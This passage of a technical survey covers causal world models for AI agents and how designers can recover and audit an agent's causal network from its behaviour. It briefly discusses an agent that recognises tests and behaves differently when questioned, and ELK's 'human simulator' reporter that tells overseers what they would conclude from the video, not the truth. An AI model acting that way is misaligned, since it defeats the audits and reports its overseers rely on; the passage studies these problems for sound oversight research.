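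Causalforge found a valid surgical intervention in 59% of the cases where one was available, but only for two kinds of action. Each intervention took a turn the agent could have used for its task, and it did not improve the agent's model because BISCUIT did not learn from the result. Mercier proposes updating the model during exploration and using a larger environment, where knowledge of one mechanism could help with more tasks.

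### A causal layer inside a neural world model

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal layer to neural world models that already learn their own states from images. An encoder turns an image into a set of numbers. The causal layer reorganises those numbers into factors that can influence one another, and a neural network uses the result and the agent's action to predict the next state.

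A matrix $A$ records the strength of the influence between each pair of factors. Training discourages loops by adding the penalty

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{A\circ A}\right)-d,$$

where $A\circ A$ is the matrix with every entry squared and $d$ is the number of factors. The exponential adds up the strengths of routes of every length through the matrix, and the trace, tr, keeps only those that return to their starting point. Subtracting $d$ removes the routes of length zero. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

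The researchers first trained the encoder and the prediction network. They then froze both and trained the causal layer, using the simulator's true state, such as the positions of objects, to give the factors a physical meaning. Finally, they retrained the prediction network with the causal layer in place.

They tested the layer with eight neural world models in four simulated environments. After changing something in the present state, such as an object's velocity, they had each model pick the correct future from a set of candidates. In the physics environment, where three bodies attract one another through gravity, the average success rate across the eight models rose from 12.4% to 23.7%, and the best results reached 41%.

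The gains were less consistent elsewhere. Across all four environments, performance improved in 21 of the 32 comparisons, stayed the same in one and got worse in ten. In the chemistry environment, one model's success rate after interventions fell from 52.6% to 35.9%. Prediction without interventions sometimes got worse too. Another model's success rate at predicting ten steps ahead in that environment dropped from 78.2% to 25.3%.

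It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the causal layer. Ding and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time in the physics environment:

| Version | Correct without intervention | Correct after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural model | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| Full system | 91.0% | 31.0% |
| Full system without the causal layer | 80.0% | 27.7% |
| Full system without alignment to the simulator's state | 9.0% | 26.7% |

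Without the causal layer, the system kept most of its advantage after interventions, so other parts of the training procedure must account for much of the gain in this test. The last row shows how much ordinary prediction depended on the simulator's state. A robot in a real building would need to get similar information from sensors or human labels.

A designer can read the matrix as a graph if the alignment succeeded. Ding and colleagues compared the matrix with the influences implied by the equations of motion and found a similar overall pattern, though the individual values did not match exactly. They describe the matrix as a first-order approximation, so it does not capture the nonlinear parts of the physics.

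However, the matrix does not fully determine the predictions. The neural network that predicts the next state comes after the causal layer and can connect any factor to any other. In the third training stage, it also receives a mixture of the reorganised state and the original one, so some information can bypass the layer. Setting an entry in the matrix to zero therefore does not guarantee that one factor stops affecting another, whereas deleting the arrow from leak to floor damage in the leak network ensures that the leak can no longer affect the predicted damage.

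### Which parts a designer can read

Only the two systems by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro are discrete Bayesian networks in the strict sense. COBRA-PPM is a causal Bayesian network, but it uses continuous variables and a simulator. The other systems have neural mechanisms, unlike the discrete networks in Da Costa's proposed class.

| System | Variables | Source of the variables | Graph | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
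| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro: explaining failures | 6 or 8 | Researchers | Learned | Probability tables |
| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro: preventing failures | 4 or 12 | Researchers | Learned | Probability tables |
| Cannizzaro and colleagues | Depends on the number of blocks and steps | Researchers | Given | Physics simulator with random errors |
| Yu and colleagues | 5 to 12 | Researchers | Learned | Neural networks |
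| Mercier | Hidden variables | Learned from images, then labelled by people | Learned beforehand | Neural networks |
| Ding and colleagues | Hidden factors | Learned from images and aligned with the simulator | Learned | Neural networks |

The accuracy figures cannot be used to rank these systems because the tasks differ too much. The one-cube model was correct for 88.2% of drops, using the exact position of a single cube dropped at random. COBRA-PPM was correct for 88.6% of three-block towers, using noisy camera measurements. Yu and colleagues' figures measure how well their method recovered dependencies, and Ding and colleagues' figures measure how often a model picked the right future.

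The systems with the most readable variables also required the most human work beforehand. Reducing StarCraft II from hundreds of variables to six made the graph easy to read, but the agent could then plan only with the variables the researchers had kept. The models that learn from images don't require researchers to choose the variables beforehand, but people or a simulator must then supply the variables' meanings.

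There is much less evidence that these models help people understand an agent than there is about the agent's performance. Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on people, while the later work mostly offers example explanations and comparisons with known physics or game rules. The missing arrow from workers to money is the clearest case of someone finding a fault by reading a learned graph. But the researchers who read that graph had built the system and knew the game, and the graph had only seven variables.

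## Recovering a causal network from an agent's behaviour

Most capable agents are large neural networks without a hand-built causal network inside them. But if an agent keeps making good decisions as its surroundings change, those decisions must depend on how the surroundings work, so it may be possible to infer a causal network from them.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that it proves only that some optimal controller chooses its actions as a fixed function of the system's state. Such a function need not contain a model of anything, since it could pick the same action in every state. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, which is a much stronger claim.

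### What an agent reveals by adapting well

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result for a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility node. Someone tells the agent how its environment has shifted, for example that decorators switch the alarm off on 30% of days, and the agent must choose a policy without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that shift. If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the graph and every probability table for the variables upstream of the utility.

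The theorem has several conditions:

- Whoever does the calculation knows the utility function.
- The decision does not affect any variable that goes on to affect the utility. This fits a forecaster or a classifier, but not a robot that closes valves.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so at least one shift changes it.
- The agent copes with shifts to every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe. These variables include all common causes.
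- The table entries and utilities do not belong to a set of exceptional values that has measure zero.

One exception is a variable X that controls only how widely Y varies around an average of zero. If only Y's average matters for the utility, changing X never changes the best decision, so nothing about X can be inferred from the agent's choices.

The theorem applies more widely because it assumes the agent is told about the shift. An agent that can cope with the shift without being told can also cope when told, by ignoring the information. Coping without being told therefore requires at least the knowledge needed to cope when told.

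Richens and Everitt also expect the agent to cope when it loses some of its inputs, and they count this loss as a local intervention. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a forum post, objects that setting an input to a constant also changes everything else that depends on it. If the alarm starts a pump, for instance, silencing the alarm also keeps the pump from starting, while covering the robot's microphone does not. On this view, the agent has to handle a kind of shift that the definition of local interventions leaves out.

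The theorem is surprising because a single decision reveals so much. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases, and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another. The doctor's decisions therefore carry information about diseases that nobody observes directly.

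The theorem also implies that an agent trained only on passive records is not guaranteed to adapt to all these shifts without further assumptions, because such records usually leave some arrows undecided. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions.

### Finding where the agent switches

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through an example small enough to do by hand in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*. Two variables, X and Y, each take the value 0 or 1. The agent chooses D, also 0 or 1, and scores 1 if D equals Y and 0 otherwise. In the true network X causes Y, with P(Y=0 | X=0) = 0.7 and P(Y=0 | X=1) = 0.1. The person questioning the agent knows the scoring rule but not these probabilities, or even whether X affects Y.

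If someone sets X to 0, the agent chooses D = 0, which shows only that Y = 0 is more likely than not. To measure the probability, the questioner needs a second intervention that pulls the other way:

1. With probability q, set X to 0. Otherwise, set Y to 1. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened.
2. Let p stand for P(Y=0 | do(X=0)). Y can be 0 only if the first intervention happened, so the overall probability that Y = 0 is qp.
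3. The agent's expected score is qp if it chooses D = 0 and 1 − qp if it chooses D = 1.
4. When q is small, the agent chooses D = 1. As q rises, it switches to D = 0 at the point where the two scores are equal, which is qp = 1/2.

The unknown probability is therefore

$$P(Y=0\mid do(X=0))=\frac{1}{2q_{\text{crit}}},$$

where $q_{\text{crit}}$ is the switching point. The agent in the example switches at q = 5/7, which gives 0.7.

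With X set to 1, the agent prefers D = 1, so the second intervention has to set Y to 0 instead. The agent now switches decisions at q = 5/9, which gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9. The two settings of X lead to different probabilities for Y, so X causes Y. The questioner has recovered the arrow from X to Y and its probability table without observing either variable.

Other utility functions follow the same reasoning. Let Δ be the advantage of the second decision over the first. At the switching point, its average over the two interventions is zero:

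$$q_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid do(X=0)]+(1-q_{\text{crit}})\,\Delta'=0.$$

Δ′ is the advantage under the second intervention, which the questioner can get directly from the utility function. The equation then gives the expected advantage under the first intervention, from which the questioner can calculate the probability.

The example's text describes the utility as "D AND Y", which would give a score of 1 only when both are 1. That cannot be right, because D = 1 would then never do worse than D = 0, and the agent would have no reason to switch. The calculation instead scores agreement between D and Y. A later workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, defines the score as 1 when the decision and the variable are equal, although its explanation still mentions "AND".

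To find the switching point, both papers draw values of q at random and count how often the agent makes the decision that suits the second intervention. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of q would typically be off by about 0.014. In this example, a binary search would be much quicker. The decision changes only once as q rises, so ten questions would locate the switch to within a thousandth.

Real agents make mistakes, and Richens and Everitt's second theorem allows for them. If regret never exceeds δ, one can still recover an approximate network, and for small δ the largest error in its tables grows in proportion to δ. In the example, the two decisions differ in expected score by |1 − 2qp|, so an agent with regret of at most 0.05 may choose the wrong one whenever the difference is smaller than that. It might switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, and the estimate of p could be anything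 from 0.667 to 0.737. The recovered graph can therefore leave out weak causal relations. If the true probabilities in two rows were 0.70 and 0.72, the questioner could not tell them apart and would miss the arrow.

Richens and Everitt tested this method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured how errors in the recovered graph and joint distribution depended on the regret bound, and compared them with random guessing. Because the policies were simulated and the environments were only the size of the X and Y example, the experiment checks the theorem but doesn't provide evidence about large trained agents.

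A third theorem shows the converse, that given an approximate causal network, one can find policies whose regret grows in proportion to the network's errors. Policies with low regret under these shifts therefore contain the same information as an accurate causal network, at least for someone with unlimited time to calculate.

### Reading the robot's network from its reports

The same method can recover the whole leak network. Suppose the building robot reports each night whether the floor is damaged and scores 1 if the report is correct. It can hear the alarm but cannot see the pipe or the floor. Writing a report does not change the floor, so the task meets the condition that the decision does not affect the environment.

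The designers describe five situations to the robot and find the value of q at which its report changes. In the first three, they hold the alarm silent so that the robot can't use it to infer which intervention happened. The last column shows how a robot would answer if it had learned the reversed network, A → L → F.

| With probability q | Otherwise | Alarm | Switch, A ← L → F | Switch, A → L → F |
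|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a leak | Make the floor undamaged | Held silent | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prevent a leak | Make the floor damaged | Held silent | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Leave the pipe alone | Make the floor damaged | Held silent | 0.554 | 0.515 |
| Force a leak | Prevent a leak | Rings by itself | 0.082 | 0.615 |
| Force a leak | Prevent a leak | Stays silent by itself | 0.938 | 0.615 |

For a robot with the correct network, the first switch gives 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8, the probability of damage during a leak. The second gives a 0.98 probability that the floor survives when there is no leak, and the third gives a 0.902 probability that it survives an ordinary night. Together, these probabilities imply that the probability of a leak is 0.1.

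Recovering the alarm's table takes one more step. The robot reports damage once the probability of a leak exceeds 0.615, which is odds of 1.6 to 1. When the alarm rings, the robot switches at q = 0.082, where the odds before hearing the alarm are 0.089 to 1. The ringing must therefore multiply the odds by 18, so an alarm is 18 times as likely with a leak as without one. By the same reasoning, silence must divide the odds by 9.5. Both conditions hold only if the alarm rings with probability 0.9 when there is a leak and 0.05 when there isn't.

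The alarm has no effect on the floor, but the designers can still recover the alarm's table because the robot uses the alarm as evidence. They can also detect the reversed arrow, because in the reversed network a forced leak does not affect the alarm. The robot then learns nothing from the alarm and switches at 0.615 whether or not the alarm rings.

A robot with the reversed network does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it has high regret when someone tampers with the alarm. If the designers set off the alarm, the robot reports a damaged floor and is right less than a tenth of the time. But it still makes the best decisions according to its own network, and the questions recover that network rather than the true one. Designers need the robot's own network to find its mistakes.

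### Agents whose actions change the environment

A robot that closes a valve or switches on a pump changes the floor it is making decisions about. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the result to such agents. In their example, an agent controls a sprinkler and gets a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and the agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain.

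The LearnCID algorithm starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards. To find the parents of a variable X, it chooses a path from X to the utility and sets the variables off that path to constants. It then changes one candidate parent at a time and uses switching points to check whether the probability of X changes. Since the other variables stay fixed, a change means that the candidate affects X directly. The algorithm works out how much each value of X affects the utility from the tables it has already recovered along the path.

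Recovering the network requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The questioner must know all the variables, the utility function and the decision's Markov blanket, which consists of the decision's parents, its children and its children's other parents. The questioner must also know every arrow among them and the conditional probability tables of the decision's children. Without those tables, the questioner could not separate the decision's effects on the environment from what the environment does by itself. The agent must also make optimal decisions under every mixture of interventions.

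In a small network, the questioner may have to supply nearly everything. The sprinkler's blanket contains the month, the rain and the grass, so the questioner has to supply the entire graph and the table for wet grass. The algorithm adds only the tables for the month and the rain. The robot's stop valve, described in the section on incentives, has the same problem. Its blanket contains the leak, the alarm and the floor, so the designers must already know that the leak causes the alarm. The method recovers more in a larger network, where many of the causes lie further upstream.

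The algorithm can also recover more when actions take time to work. For a POMDP, Ceriscioli and Mohan include a copy of each variable at two successive time steps and treat the earlier decision as an ordinary variable with a fixed policy. The questioner then needs to know only what the decision affects within its own time step. If closing the valve affects the floor an hour later, the algorithm can recover that effect.

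The procedure assumes that the same tables apply at every step. In one of their examples, an agent controls a farm's irrigation. Data from two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, because the rain has already soaked the soil. Someone would have to repeat the procedure in the dry season or add the season to the state.

The method can use one well-adapted agent to learn about an environment the agent shares with others. The questioner treats the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables with fixed policies, recovers the network, and uses it to work out those agents' best policies. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, identify conditions under which one such agent is enough. The earlier workshop papers assume optimal agents and leave agents with some regret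 to later work.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Few people can subject an agent to every possible shift, but many agents accept instructions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the complete state and get from any state to any other.

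A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

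The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a stiff valve closes with probability 0.7 whenever the robot turns it. The robot must make 100 attempts, returning to the same starting state each time. It can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r. An optimal robot takes the second option when r is small and switches to the first when r reaches 70, the median number of successes. If its actions show which option it has chosen, an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

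The threshold r does the same job here as the weight q in the earlier method. Each gives the observer a dial to turn until the agent changes its mind. A less reliable robot might switch somewhat early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. For any δ below 1 and any n above 1, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where P is the true transition probability. Some values show how the bound behaves.

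| True probability | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 101 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent reveals an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on very long tasks. But for a rare event with a true probability of 0.01, the figure used earlier for a new leak starting in any hour, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent could meet the bound without having learned that leaks happen.

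The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be achieved immediately after one action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. A robot that turns a valve by hand because this works better than using a wrench behaves the same way whether the success rates are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The agent in the X and Y example also makes a single decision, but the shifts let us vary its environment and observe when its choice changes, which is not possible for a short-sighted agent in a fixed environment.

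Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem did not guarantee an accurate model. The recovery still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for real agents, which rarely do well at everything, although a building has far more than 20 states and they are not all fully visible.

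The recovered model consists of transition probabilities, with no causal graph over the variables. Suppose the state records the leak and the alarm, and both can change within the same hour. The transition probabilities show how often each combination follows a given state and action. Richens and colleagues observe that these probabilities do not generally show which of two variables in the same time step causes the other. An agent can therefore plan perfectly for any goal in an unchanged building and still be wrong about what would happen if someone tampered with the alarm. This means that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

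The model is also hard to read without a graph. With 30 yes-or-no variables, it has more than $10^{18}$ entries for each action, and someone would still have to find the arrows that could reduce them to a set of small tables.

### Questioning an agent in a simulator

The methods so far infer an agent's expectations from its choices. Asking what happens when the agent acts is easier. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) connect an agent to a simulator and give it a starting state and a short plan. The agent carries out the plan in the simulator and reports how many steps it completed and the final state. From many such results, their algorithm infers what each action requires and what it changes.

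The user supplies a vocabulary of terms, such as "the truck is at this location", and defines each one. The agent only has to supply the names of its actions, so its internal design does not matter.

Varying the starting state shows which conditions an action needs. Suppose a driving robot has only set out from places painted blue. A model learned from records of those trips might allow driving only from blue places. The questioner can settle this by starting the robot in a place that isn't blue, and can then learn the effects of actions by choosing which ones to run. Verma and Srivastava prove that the recovered model contains all the causal relations in the agent's true action model and no others.

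They tested the algorithm on agents that used standard planning problems.

| Problem | Possible conditions | Actions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |

They also questioned two agents that reported the state as an image, using classifiers they had written to translate the images into the user's terms. The algorithm found the correct model for both, using 201 and 252 questions on average. FAMA, an earlier method that learns from records of actions, sometimes came close to the correct model with less data, but its accuracy fluctuated as it received more.

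This small number of questions is enough because the setting is simple. An action always has the same result in a given state, so one trial shows what it does there, and the agent can see the entire state. Such a model could not include probabilities like the leak network's 0.8 and 0.02. If the agent reported which condition had failed, the questioner would need even fewer questions, only two per action. But the agent might have to try the action in every possible state to answer.

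The recovered model describes what the agent's actions do in the simulator. It shows under what conditions the robot can disconnect the alarm, but not what the robot expects to gain by doing so. If the simulator omits the pump connected to the alarm, the model does too.

### Whether designers can always inspect an agent

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorem that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. They hope this will help in fields where neural networks perform well but people understand little, such as controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. Richens and colleagues add that the recovered model becomes more accurate as an agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when safety concerns become more serious.

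The theorems establish that the policy and the model carry the same information. Two robots could give identical reports in every situation even if one calculates each report from a leak network and the other looks it up in an enormous list. An observer would recover the same network from both, because the list determines the network without containing it explicitly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

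There is still some reason to think the agent stores a model. The weight q can take any value between 0 and 1, and interventions can be combined in endless ways, so no finite list could cover every case exactly. An agent that handles situations it never met in training has probably learned something more compact than a list, but showing this requires looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a study in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello. When the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match.

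The difference matters mainly to designers who want to fix a mistake, rather than only predict the agent's decisions under the shifts they have tested. Reversing an arrow in the robot's explicit network immediately changed its plan, but reversing it in a network recovered from behaviour changes only the designers' description of the agent. They would have to retrain the agent to change what it does.

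In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that beliefs fitted in this way may have nothing to do with the world. One might be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem assumes competence instead of rationality, so the causal network recovered from the agent's behaviour has to be approximately true of the environment.

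Richens and colleagues also offer a version closer to Savage's. If an agent's behaviour is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. This version needs less than Savage's theorem, because the observer only has to see which action the agent prefers, not how it ranks the others. Its assumption is also more convenient for an audit than the assumption that the agent has low regret under every shift. To confirm low regret, designers would need to know the best policy for each shift, or impose the shifts and measure the results, and either way they could learn the causal network without the agent. But the weaker assumption can also fail, if the agent plans badly. Such an agent may know more than its choices reveal, and Richens and colleagues concede that examining its internal activations might then work better.

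Every method that relies on choices also needs the right utility function. Suppose the robot treats missing real damage as twice as bad as a false report, so it reports damage whenever the probability exceeds one third. In the first test it will switch at q = 0.417, and designers who assume equal penalties would calculate a probability of 1.2. That value is impossible, so they would know something is wrong. In the second test they would calculate a 0.265 probability of damage without a leak instead of 0.02, and they could miss the error because 0.265 is plausible.

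The number of questions is a more practical obstacle. If nobody knows any of the arrows in advance, LearnCID needs roughly $n^2b^nN$ questions, where n is the number of variables, b is the largest number of values any of them has, and N is the number of questions per switching point. With N = 1,000, that is about 100 million questions for ten yes-or-no variables and about $10^{15}$ for thirty. A binary search would reduce N but not the exponential factor $b^n$, which comes from trying every combination of values for the other variables. The task takes far fewer questions when actions have deterministic results and the agent reports them directly, as in Verma and Srivastava's work, which used a few hundred.

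Finally, the agent may behave differently when someone tests it. All these methods treat the agent's answers as a fair sample of its policy. If a robot has one policy in a simulator and another in a building, questioning it in the simulator recovers only the network that fits the first policy. The causal method is especially vulnerable because the questioner has to tell the robot about each shift. A shift that forces a leak with probability 0.625 and otherwise guarantees an undamaged floor would hardly ever occur in a real building, so a question about it is easy to recognise as a test. Designers can compare the recovered network's predictions with the robot's decisions in ordinary service, but that checks only the shifts that occur there.

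## Whether the variables mean what their labels say

Every check so far relies on the assumption that the node called "leak" stands for a leak. But the label isn't used in the calculations, so renaming the node "variable 1" would not change any probability or plan. The robot could therefore work with a badly named node indefinitely.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, that naming procedures "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" made it easy to credit programs with understanding and goals. He called such names wishful mnemonics and suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" instead, then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone of what the procedure did.

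Statisticians have the same problem with factor analysis, which uses a few hidden variables, called factors, to explain the correlations between test scores. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 complaint by the statistician Brian Everitt that investigators name these factors and then treat them as real things. On his view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. He still thought hidden variables were useful to a scientist who already has a theory and is willing to assume that the variables match its concepts.

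### How a label can be wrong

Suppose the entries in the "leak" column of the robot's log come from a moisture sensor beneath the pipe, and nobody inspects the pipe itself. The sensor reads wet during 95% of leaks and on 5% of other nights, when someone has mopped nearby. The robot learns an arrow from "leak" to floor damage from this log, with a probability of damage of 0.55 when the entry is "yes" and 0.025 when it is "no". A designer would probably accept the arrow and the numbers.

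In the robot's network, wiping the sensor dry now counts as preventing a leak. The network predicts that this will cut the risk of floor damage from 0.098 to 0.025, but the real risk stays at 0.098. If the variable had been labelled "sensor reads wet", a plumber would have rejected its arrow to floor damage at once, because a wet sensor does not damage floors.

A node can also combine several causes. If "leak" covers both burst pipes and rain through the window, the effect of preventing a leak depends on whether someone stops the pipes from bursting or keeps the rain out. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because the effect of lowering it depends on whether LDL or HDL falls.

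An agent that forms its own variables may use one that people have no word for. For example, a node might switch on whenever the pipes hum and the air is humid, because that combination predicts damage. "Leak" could be the closest label and be correct on nine out of ten nights when the node is on, but nothing in the network would show that it was wrong on the other night.

### Variables that designers supply

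Designers who choose the variables can define them before collecting data. They might define "leak" to mean that a plumber who inspected the pipe would find water escaping. The label is then right as long as the recorded values follow the definition, which they did not in the sensor example.

If nobody records leaks, nothing in the data ties the "leak" node to its definition. The agent can still fit the tables with the expectation–maximisation algorithm, but records of alarms and floor damage determine only three independent numbers, while the leak network's tables contain five. Infinitely many sets of tables therefore fit equally well, including one in which "leak" is an exact copy of the alarm and another in which its "yes" and "no" are swapped. Having a plumber check the pipe on even a few nights would rule out many of these.

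### Variables that an agent adds

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that adds variables when its network cannot account for what happens. In the paper's example, a farming agent knows about grain, fertiliser, soil and rainfall when a fungus ruins its barley. It has no concept of fungus or fungicide and is unlikely to discover either by planting more barley, so it also learns from an expert.

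The agent works as follows:

1. It observes the conditions, acts, and records the outcome and the reward. It usually takes the action that looks best but chooses at random 30% of the time.
2. It looks for signs of a missing variable. If two trials agree on everything that it believes affects the reward, but the rewards differ, something else must matter. Conflicting advice is another sign. If the expert prefers opposite actions on two days that look identical to the agent, the days must have differed in some way.
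3. It asks the expert a question. Asking what it cares about besides yield and protein might bring the answer "bad publicity". Asking what differed between two days might bring the answer "temperature". It can also ask what a variable affects. The expert sometimes volunteers advice after a run of poor decisions, and this may mention an unknown action such as applying pesticide. Each message contains at most one new term.
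4. It adds the new variable to its network. It cannot recover the variable's past values, so it discards its old counts but keeps the probabilities they produced, in the form of imaginary cases.
5. It gives each possible arrow to or from the new variable a low starting probability of 0.1. It then searches for a probable graph that has no cycles and connects every variable to the reward.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent started with only two of the variables, one action and one outcome. The table gives the average reward that each agent's policy lost, compared with the best policy, after 3,000 trials and messages. It covers the problems on which the main agent did best and worst.

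| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises its two-variable network | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but forgets its old probabilities | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Adds variables and keeps its old probabilities | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The main agent discovered 19 of the 21 variables on average, and the forgetful one 17. Knowing every variable in advance gave better policies but often took three to eight times as long to compute, because the agent had to consider many more possible arrows before it had much data. Constant advice did not help, because each message used up one of the agent's trials. An expert who interrupted at almost every mistake sent up to 15 times as many messages, and the agent's total reward fell from about 70,000 to 49,000 on the best problem.

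On the barley problem, the agent's policy became nearly optimal, but its graph was less accurate. In one run, chosen at random, it never discovered weeds or infestation, so it drew an arrow straight from the number of insects to the yield. It also reversed the arrow from nitrogen to protein. Innes and colleagues did not score the graphs, since different graphs can lead to the same best policy. These errors matter more to a designer who wants to read the graph.

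The new variables have human names because a person supplied them. However, the experiments assume that the expert is never wrong and that the agent can observe whatever a word refers to as soon as it hears the word. They therefore don't test whether a variable could come to mean something other than what its label says. A building robot that heard "condensation" from a plumber would still have to learn to recognise it, and might apply the word to every fogged window.

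### Variables learned from raw observations

An agent that learns its variables from camera images receives no names for them. Several models can predict the images equally well while organising the hidden variables differently, and Kori and Russo list how much each part of such models may differ.

| Part of the world model | What may differ between equally good models |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, as a list of numbers | The numbers may be mixed together, rescaled and shifted. Under stronger assumptions, only their order, scales and zero points may differ |
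| Objects | Which position in the list belongs to which object |
| Attributes of one object | The numbers within an attribute may be mixed, rescaled and shifted |
| Relations between objects | The objects' labels, and the scale and zero point of each relation |
| Causal graph | Any arrow directions that Markov equivalence leaves open |

Suppose the true variables are the depth of water, d, and its temperature, t. A model that stores d + t and d − t loses no information and can predict the same images, but neither number is the depth. Changing only the first number would change both the depth and the temperature. Under the stronger assumptions, one of the stored numbers depends only on the depth, but a value of zero may not mean there is no water, and the number may fall as the water rises.

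For yes-or-no variables, rescaling means swapping "yes" and "no". A learner that had recovered the three-node leak network perfectly could still assign the names in 6 ways and the values in 8, giving 48 possible labellings. With ten variables, there are more than 3.7 billion.

Designers therefore have to bring in information from outside the images. They can use records from nights when a plumber inspected the pipe to identify which variable tracks leaks and which of its values means "yes". A few measured depths can fix a scale and a zero point. Designers also have to specify which of an object's numbers together represent one attribute. Experiments can determine the remaining causal arrows.

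The names also have to be consistent across the model. Kori and Russo describe a robot whose model can list a red block and a blue block in either order. Two models with opposite orders make the same predictions and decisions, provided that the action "push the red block" refers to the red block's position in each list. Swapping the robot's names for leak and alarm without updating its actions would make pressing the test button appear to cause a leak. Matching each part of two models separately does not guarantee that the robot's plans in one will work in the other.

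### Translating between the agent's network and a person's

Inspected nights can fix a label's meaning only if the inspector is right. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines what happens when the inspector is wrong. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's model might represent the theft even though the video looks fine to the people watching.

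The report describes two hypothetical Bayesian networks. One belongs to the AI and contains whatever variables predict the video best. The other belongs to a person and contains familiar variables, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. People train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's network and answers questions in the person's terms. They want a direct translator, which finds the part of the AI's network that corresponds to the diamond and reports its value. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Whenever people can judge the situation correctly, both kinds of reporter give the same answers.

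The building robot could have the same problem with "leak". Suppose an inspector labels nights from a camera image, and something covers the lens on one night in a hundred, whether or not there is a leak. A leak then goes unseen on one night in a thousand, so 100 labelled nights have a 90% chance of including no such case. If one does occur, the inspector writes "no leak". That label is evidence against the node that tracks real leaks and for a node that tracks the image, so collecting more labels of this kind would make the problem worse.

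The report considers remedies such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and for each it describes a case where training could still produce the human simulator. It uses Bayesian networks to make the problem concrete and does not assume that a trained AI contains one. But an agent with an explicit network has the same problem if it chose the variables itself.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a way around the translation problem. His "scientist AI" would express its hidden variables in natural language from the start, and learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true given a context and the data. People could then read every variable, but they would still need evidence that the AI uses "the pipe is leaking" to mean that the pipe is leaking, rather than that people tend to say it is.

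### When a hidden variable can be translated

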